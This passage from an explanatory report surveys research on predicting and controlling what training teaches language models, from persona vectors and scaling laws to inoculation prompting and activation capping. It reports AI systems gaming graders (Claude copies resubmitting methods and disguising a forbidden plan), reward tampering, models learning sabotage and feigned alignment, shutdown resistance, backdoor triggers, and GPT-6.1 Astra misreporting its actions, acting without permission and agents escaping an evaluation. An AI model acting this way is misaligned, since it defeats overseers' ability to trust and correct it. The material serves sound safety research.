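Shared starting weights are therefore a good predictor of strong transfer, but in rare cases a student with different starting weights gained as much as 61 points.

Some of the information was in how often each number occurred. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that had the same frequencies but no other pattern. This preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer in the Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo, another family of models. Another explanation is that transfer depends on the few positions in a sequence where teachers with different traits would choose different tokens. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), leaving these positions out of the loss removes most of the transfer.

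Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. When they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common method that keeps the original weights fixed and trains a much smaller set of added ones, the transfer was strongest with a moderate number of added weights. It disappeared when they trained all the original weights instead. The transfer also depended on the instructions that preceded the question. In one case, 50% of the student's answers mentioned wolves when the instructions matched those used in its fine-tuning, and 13% did when there were no instructions, compared with 9% before fine-tuning.

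Tang and colleagues did obtain transfer when they trained all the weights of a small Pythia model, so transfer doesn't always require LoRA. The two studies used different models, which may explain the disagreement.

More complex abilities can also pass between models. *Beyond Owls* (2026) describes a teacher model that had learned an arbitrary numerical function. The function explained 92% of the variation in the teacher's outputs and 38% of the variation in the outputs of a student trained on teacher answers unrelated to the function.

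### Predicting loss and predicting abilities

Developers can forecast some results of training quite well. A scaling law is a formula that relates a network's loss to its size, the amount of training data or the computation used to train it. For example, in the formula that Brehmer and colleagues fitted to the ordinary transformer, using ten times as much computation reduces the loss to 54% of its previous value. Developers can fit such a formula to several small models and use it to predict the loss of a larger one.

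Performance on the tasks users care about is harder to predict. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reviewed existing data on how task performance changes as pre-training loss falls. A linear scaling law closely fitted the results in only 39% of cases, and apparently harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend.

Part of the difficulty comes from how people score tasks. Suppose a calculation takes ten steps and a single mistake makes the answer wrong. If a model gets each step right 80% of the time, it solves 11% of the problems. At 90% it solves 35%, and at 95% it solves 60%. Steady progress on the steps can therefore look like a sudden jump on the task. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) notes that choosing the measure carefully removes some of this irregularity but not all. It also reports that loss is a good guide to ability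 as long as the pre-training data stay the same.

The loss is also an average over many tokens, so it can fall while performance on one task gets worse. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a network that predicts task accuracy from the losses on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, it outperformed one common kind of scaling law by 44%.

So far, language models have forecast training runs poorly. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), no forecaster consistently beat the simple guess that performance would stay at its latest value. In runs that never improved again, GPT-5.6 Sol predicted an improvement in 81% of its answers, and Claude Opus 5 in 85%.

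Scaling laws also don't cover most of the behaviour described in this section. The 50 ResNets had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary images, so a curve for that accuracy could not have shown which would do well on pixelated ones.

### Forecasting character from the data

Researchers can forecast a model's character by looking at how the training data affect its activations. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors for this purpose in 2025. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how to calculate one. A model first produces some answers that show a trait and some that do not. The persona vector is the average activation for the first group minus the average for the second.

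Suppose each activation has only two numbers. Flattering answers average (3, 1) and plain answers average (1, 1), so the vector for flattery is the difference, (2, 0). To check a set of training answers, we measure how far its average activation lies along this direction, which here is just the first number. A set that averages (2.5, 4) lies at 2.5 and one that averages (1.2, 0) lies at 1.2, so fine-tuning on the first set seems more likely to make the model flattering.

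According to *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), Chen and colleagues found a strong correlation between how far fine-tuning moved a model along a persona vector and how much of the corresponding trait it then showed. Researchers can measure both only after training. To make forecasts beforehand, Chen and colleagues proposed projecting the training data onto the vectors to flag suspicious datasets. This could be useful because the danger isn't always obvious to a reader. For example, fine-tuning on mathematics problems with invalid solutions made models more inclined to behave in an "evil" way. *Concept Influence* (2026) reports higher accuracy from combining such vectors with gradients, which estimate each training example's effect on the model.

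A persona vector only measures a trait that somebody thought to look for. Wang and colleagues instead tried to simulate the effect of fine-tuning on a whole data set. They averaged the activations that its examples produce in the model before fine-tuning, then added a multiple of this average to the model's activations while it answered questions. This took about a fifth of the computing time of fine-tuning. They tested the method on data sets that looked harmless but changed how often Qwen3-14B named a certain animal, place or leader as its favourite.

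| Favourite | Before fine-tuning | Predicted | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The predictions for pandas and the UK were close. The prediction for Reagan was in the right direction but far too small, and the one for New York was in the wrong direction. Wang and colleagues tried several multiples of the average and reported the best result for each case. In a real forecast, nobody would know in advance which multiple was best, so these figures probably overstate the method's accuracy.

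Zhang and colleagues used activations recorded before fine-tuning to predict how well a model would behave on individual questions after fine-tuning. The activations explained 20% to 50% of the variation, which could help developers decide which questions to test first.

### How good are the forecasts?

*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) measured how surprising its results were by asking machine-learning researchers to predict them. Automated searches first found 6,575 small data sets that looked fairly ordinary but changed a model's behaviour on other subjects. For example, one set of everyday questions and answers led a model to apologise repeatedly when criticised.

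Twenty-one researchers then read examples from some of these data sets and chose which of eight behaviours each set would cause. Many sets caused several of the behaviours, so a random guess would have been right 50% of the time. The researchers were right 63% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 86%. Much of the model's advantage came from often choosing resistance to shutdown, which 67% of the sets in the study caused. When only the behaviour the search had aimed for counted as correct, the researchers scored 21% and the model 57%, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

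Ye and colleagues searched for data whose effects were hard to predict, so people might be better at predicting the effects of ordinary data. But ordinary data can also have unexpected effects. Ye and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a set of business-skills examples used to train Claude Opus 4.7 made the model more dishonest.

Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, compared several ways of forecasting the side effects of fine-tuning. They fine-tuned three models to show more of one trait, such as cooperation or spitefulness, and measured how 23 other traits changed. A typical side effect was about a quarter as large as the intended change. The table gives the rank correlation between each forecast and the measured effects, where 1 means the forecast ranked the effects in exactly the right order and 0 means no relation.

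| Basis of the forecast | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on other models | 0.71 |
| Instructing the same model to show the trait, without training | 0.58 |
| Predictions by Claude Opus 5.5 | about 0.35 |
| Correlations between traits in people | 0.32 |
| Qwen3.5-9B's predictions about itself | 0.23 |

Human psychology was sometimes a misleading guide to how training would change the models' behaviour. Training for cooperation made them more willing to comply with harmful requests and less caring towards users, the opposite of what correlations in people would suggest.

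Trial runs gave better forecasts than anyone's reasoning about the data. Hunter and colleagues still conclude that generalisation "remains hard to predict". The value of a trial also depends on the models involved. Ye and colleagues used a model with 1.7 billion weights to find their data sets, and 72% of the sets had the same side effect in all five of the other models they tried, the largest with 14 billion. Some effects did not reappear even when they repeated the fine-tuning on the same model. A trial of the insecure code on models of these sizes would have given the wrong answer about DeepSeek-V3.1.

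## How far can training control what a network does?

Developers who can't predict the side effects of training can still try to correct them. They choose the examples and the rewards, and they can read and change every weight and activation.

### What a reward strengthens

In policy-gradient methods, the common kind of reinforcement learning that adjusts the probabilities of actions directly, the reward is a number that sets how much the weights change after an action. The network doesn't need to represent the reward or aim at it. Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that, at least for these methods, it is a mistake to describe reinforcement learning as giving a network the goal of earning reward, as people often do.

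Suppose a cleaning robot decides whether to pick something up. The input x₁ is 1 if it sees litter, x₂ is 1 if the wall is blue, and x₃ is 1 if its network is representing the fact that a person may press a reward button. The probability of picking the object up is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃))

If the robot does pick it up and then gets a reward R, the simplest policy-gradient rule changes each weight by

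Δwᵢ = ηR(1 − p)xᵢ

All three weights start at 0, so p is 0.5. The robot sees litter in a blue room, picks it up and gets a reward of 1. With η = 0.2, the weights for litter and for blue walls each rise by 0.2 × 1 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.1, and p rises to 0.55. The third weight stays at 0 because x₃ was 0. The reward has strengthened the robot's response to litter and, by accident, to blue walls, but it has not made the robot seek reward.

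Turner argues that selecting for networks that earn a lot of reward need not produce networks that pursue reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies the reward. He adds that evolution selected for reproductive success, yet people don't pursue it above everything else. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. The CoinRun agent was not a reward optimiser by this definition, since it ran past the coin that would have earned it reward.

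Theorems also guarantee that some learning methods end up with the behaviour that earns the most reward, provided the agent tries every action often enough. Turner points out that a real robot doing so would soon destroy itself. But his argument doesn't cover every algorithm. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports the writer gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. A program that predicts the reward of each possible plan and carries out the best one does aim at reward, because someone designed it that way.

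Turner's argument is harder to defend for language models. Their pre-training text describes rewards, tests and graders, so when reinforcement learning begins, a model may already be considering what the grader will check. In that case x₃ is 1, and the same formula strengthens that consideration along with everything else. Turner acknowledged in 2025 that he had overlooked this possibility.

### Models that exploit their graders

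Reward hacking is when a model gets a high score in a way its developers did not intend. For example, a model asked to write a program may write one that just returns the answers the tests expect. Tampering with the reward itself is different, and closer to what Turner doubted. In a 2024 experiment at Anthropic, Denison and colleagues trained a model on increasingly serious exploits, then gave it a chance to edit the code that computed its reward. It did so in well under 1% of trials.

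Exploiting a test is more common. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had copies of Claude Opus 4.8 invent training methods, and scored each method on a set of tests. A monitor read the copies' work, including their written reasoning, and confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases. In 26 of these, Claude resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. In others, it copied the tests' format into its training data or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer.

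These cases show that a model can reason about its grader, and when it does, a reward could strengthen that reasoning. They don't show that Claude valued the score for its own sake, because it had instructions to raise the score.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (Anthropic, November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues studied what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. They gave a model information about ways to exploit tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training that were open to such exploits. The model learned to cheat. It also began to do things that none of the tasks had rewarded: cooperate with malicious users, pretend to share its developers' aims, and attempt sabotage when working as a coding agent.

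Ordinary safety training, which used chat-like prompts, made the model behave well in chats but not in agentic tasks, where it works through many steps with tools. Three remedies worked better: preventing the cheating, using more varied safety training, and telling the model during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable. The study shows that cheating can lead to worse conduct, but not how often this happens, because the researchers supplied the exploits and chose vulnerable tasks.

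### Inoculation prompting

The third remedy is to ask for the unwanted behaviour during training. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) did this by adding an instruction to each fine-tuning example, then removed the instruction when they tested the model.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to mathematics questions, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally, a model trained this way also answers questions on other subjects in Spanish and in capitals. When the training examples began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. When they began with an instruction about capitals instead, it later answered in Spanish in ordinary letters.

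The training formulas suggest why. Suppose, for simplicity, that the model chooses its language in a single step, and that it would choose Spanish 1% of the time without the instruction and 95% of the time with it.

| Training example | Probability of Spanish (p) | Loss, −ln p | Error, 1 − p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the instruction | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.99 |
| With the instruction | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

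The error is about 20 times smaller with the instruction, so training changes the weights much less. Similarly, Kamin's rats learned little about the tone because the light already predicted the shock. But the capitals are still unexpected, so the network continues to learn them.

Tan and colleagues tested this explanation by teaching a smaller model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish. "You are Bob" then worked about as well as an explicit instruction to speak Spanish. A matching experiment with Alice, who wrote in capitals, showed a weaker effect, so the explanation is probably incomplete.

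The method also reduced emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure code, on examples of reward hacking, and on unpopular tastes in art and music, such as out-of-tune recorder solos. Each set made the model give some misaligned answers on other subjects. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples greatly reduced these answers in all three cases, while the model still learned the narrow behaviour. A similar instruction that didn't mention any fault in the code had no such effect.

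An instruction against a trait is hard to write when nobody has noticed the trait, but a vague description is sometimes enough. In another test, the model learned to misbehave only when a secret marker appeared in the prompt. An instruction that mentioned "an unusual token" largely prevented this without identifying the marker. Instructions that mentioned no trigger did much less.

Inoculation doesn't erase the trait either. Some instructions at test time, including one about writing code, brought the misalignment back. Small changes in wording also mattered, and inoculating GPT-4.1 against Spanish made it learn to write in capital letters less well, for unclear reasons. Tan and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning, but the Anthropic study got its result with reinforcement learning.

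### Steering during training

A developer can do something similar with numbers instead of words. Runjin Chen and colleagues, who introduced persona vectors as a way to predict changes in character, also proposed using them during fine-tuning, a method they call preventative steering.

In the earlier example, activations averaged (1, 1) for plain answers and (3, 1) for flattering ones, so the vector for flattery was (2, 0). If the fine-tuning data are flattering, training has to raise the first number from 1 to 3. If the developer adds (2, 0) to the activations throughout training, the first number is already 3, so training doesn't have to change the weights to produce flattery. When the developer stops adding the vector after training, the activations return to (1, 1). Adding only (1.5, 0) would leave a gap of 0.5, which training would close by changing the weights.

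Runjin Chen and colleagues reported that this reduced unwanted changes of character and damaged general ability less than steering the finished model did. The method needs access to the activations and a vector for each trait. Somebody therefore has to think of each trait first, which is also the main weakness of inoculation.

### Keeping a model in character

A well-trained model may still behave differently late in a conversation. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction in the activations that measures how far a model has moved from its usual assistant character. Three open models, with 27 to 70 billion weights, answered the same 240 questions in up to 275 roles, such as consultant, ghost and bard. The Assistant Axis is the average activation for a model's normal answers minus the average for its answers in other roles.

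They then ran conversations of up to 15 turns in which another model played the user. The models stayed close to the assistant end of the axis when they helped with code or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. The user's latest message was a good predictor of where the next reply would fall on the axis (explaining 53% to 77% of the variation), but not of how far the model would move from its previous position.

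These results bear on whether the assistant character is an attractor. In one conversation, Lu and colleagues told a model to play a broker of illegal stock-market tips. Several ordinary requests for explanations brought the model back towards the assistant end, where it refused the next harmful request about half the time. The model did return after a disturbance, but the user's questions seem to have pulled it back, whereas a marble rolls to the bottom of a bowl unaided. Pushing two of the models far in the other direction made them write mystical, poetic prose. This resembles the spiritual bliss in Claude's conversations, although the study did not include Claude.

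To prevent drift, Lu and colleagues set a minimum value for a model's position on the axis, a method they call activation capping. At each step they replace the activations h with

h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

where v is the axis, scaled to length 1, and τ is the minimum. If v is (1, 0), τ is 3 and h is (1.2, 4), the position on the axis is 1.2. This is 1.8 too low, so the formula changes h to (3, 4). If h is (3.5, 4), nothing changes.

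They tested capping on two of the models with prompts that told them to play characters likely to help with harmful requests. Without capping, such prompts succeeded 65% to 89% of the time across the three models. Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60%, without lowering scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge, instruction-following and emotional intelligence. It also helped in some long conversations with simulated users in distress. An uncapped model encouraged one such user to withdraw from other people, while the capped version suggested spending time with them.

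Much of the harmful behaviour remained, however. Lu and colleagues also chose the layers and the minimum value by comparing results on these same kinds of test, so the method may work less well on new ones. Distance from the assistant is only a rough sign of danger, because an angel and a demon are about equally far from it. None of the models tested was a frontier model or used extended reasoning. Capping compensates for what training failed to fix, but it doesn't change the weights, so it has to run every time the model does.

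### Automating the search for fixes

Developers can also try many training methods and keep the one that works best. In the study where some of the automated researchers cheated, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had them work on ten known failures, including deceiving users, flattering their opinions and inventing facts. For each failure, five copies of Claude read earlier research, proposed methods and tried them on a small open model with two to seven billion weights. Each attempt trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. The copies could read one another's results, but they could not see the test questions or train the model on answers from a stronger model.

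The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved. If a model passes 40% of a test before training and 70% afterwards, it has closed half of the gap to 100% and scores 0.5. The overall score was the geometric mean of the scores on three to five such tests (the nth root of the product of n scores), so a method could not win by doing well on some tests and ignoring another. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0 give an overall score of 0, whereas their ordinary average is 0.6.

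For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also improved the model on a test hidden from Claude. The chosen methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and in nearly all comparisons they reduced the failure in conversations with an automated auditor. When Claude optimised only one test, the improvement did not carry over to others.

In two runs on flattery with the complete system, the best methods closed only 23% and 29% of the gap. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly damaged performance in mathematics, general knowledge or instruction-following, but the methods they kept could have harmed other abilities unnoticed.

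They compared the results with ideas from 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. Claude's best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures that these people addressed, and it took Claude an average of 6.4 hours to do this. The comparison favours Claude, because each person had at most eight hours and could not revise an idea after seeing it tested. Claude's score was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck.

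In a last experiment, closer to a commercial setting, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for a slightly more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, and with only 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65% on the auditor's tests of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The scores cover only those failures, so they don't show that the two versions were about equally safe overall.

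All of this depends on having a test to optimise. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) warns that much alignment research has no reliable test. Even if no system is trying to deceive anyone, automated researchers could then produce convincing work with errors that neither they nor people notice, leaving developers confident in a model they had failed to align.

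### The case of GPT-6.1 Astra

How well training controls a model can change from one version to the next. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model, released in September 2026, stays within its authorised scope better than its predecessor. The company credits changes ranging from the pre-training data to how answers were graded in reinforcement learning.

But at the end of September, OpenAI dropped the planned October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes failed to report accurately what it had done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking for permission and at times tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe.

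GPT-6.1 had also improved by stopping less often before a task was complete. In Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, describes how hard it is to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles.

Turner's account of reward suggests how such a conflict could arise. Suppose a grader gives 1 for a finished task and 0 for an unfinished one. If nobody is there to reply, an agent that stops to ask permission gets 0, while one that carries on without permission gets 1, and the reward strengthens whatever made it carry on. This is only one possibility, and OpenAI said it would investigate the actual cause.

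Outside tests also complicate the claim about GPT-6 Astra, since a model can evidently improve on its developer's tests of a trait and get worse on someone else's. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute ran simulated cybersecurity tasks in which GPT-6 Astra went beyond its stated limits more often than earlier OpenAI models, sometimes after reasoning that the action was out of scope. The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and noted that the model may have behaved differently because it recognised a simulation.

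OpenAI combines training with other safeguards. In July 2026, its agents escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation and gained access to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Path to Astra*, published by OpenAI, says that OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks. It strengthened the models' alignment training, isolated the training systems more strictly, and expanded its monitoring. The isolation and monitoring are meant to limit the damage when training fails.

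### Can people aim what they have grown?

Two opposing views of controllability start from the same facts about training. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that developers grow AI systems instead of designing them, because they understand the procedure that adjusts the weights but not the mechanisms it produces. Training favours any mechanism that produces good behaviour during training, and many different goals would do that. They compare this with evolution, which gave people a taste for sweet food because it helped their ancestors survive. People later invented sweeteners with no calories, and a far more capable AI would likewise have new ways to pursue whatever it had come to want. They conclude that nobody can reliably give such a system the intended goals with present methods, and that a single failure could kill everyone.

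Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope take the opposite view in *AI is easy to control* (2023), arguing that a network should be easier to shape than any animal or person. Someone who trains a dog or raises a child can only observe behaviour and respond to it, whereas developers can calculate how every weight in a network contributed to an error and adjust them all accordingly. Developers can also choose everything the network learns from, copy it, test the copies in thousands of situations, and return to an earlier version if something goes wrong.

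The experiments support the first half of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. The CoinRun agent, the models fine-tuned on insecure code and the models that learned to cheat on coding tasks all acquired behaviour that fitted their training but nobody had asked for. People could often correct this behaviour once they had identified it. Varying the coin's position made the CoinRun agent pursue the coin much more reliably, and adding a single sentence prevented most of the misalignment from insecure code.

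Belrose and Pope are right that developers have tools which no animal trainer has. Nanda and colleagues made a network's arithmetic fail by deleting particular frequencies from it, and activation capping corrects a model in the middle of a reply. But developers who can change any weight may not know which ones to change. Where training left the two smoke-detector weights unequal, anyone with access to them could make them equal by hand, because each has an obvious meaning. Developers can similarly build a known symmetry into a network's architecture, but nobody knows how to build in a rule such as "stay within the scope of the task".

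People also disagree about whether lessons from weaker systems will carry over to stronger ones. The evidence so far is mixed. The methods that Claude found kept working on models several times larger, and Sonnet 5 improved a model slightly more capable than itself. But training on insecure code affected the largest open models much more reliably than the smaller ones. None of these systems is nearly as capable as the ones Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind, so the experiments can't settle their main claim.

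GPT-6.1 Astra provides some evidence for both sides. OpenAI had complete access to the weights and the data, and had apparently improved the same trait in the previous version, yet it still produced a model that overstepped its limits. But OpenAI also found the fault before release and could withhold the model. Finding it depended on tests whose results the model did not manage to distort. The model also gave inaccurate accounts of its own actions, and if that became more common or harder to detect, developers would have less reason to trust the tests.
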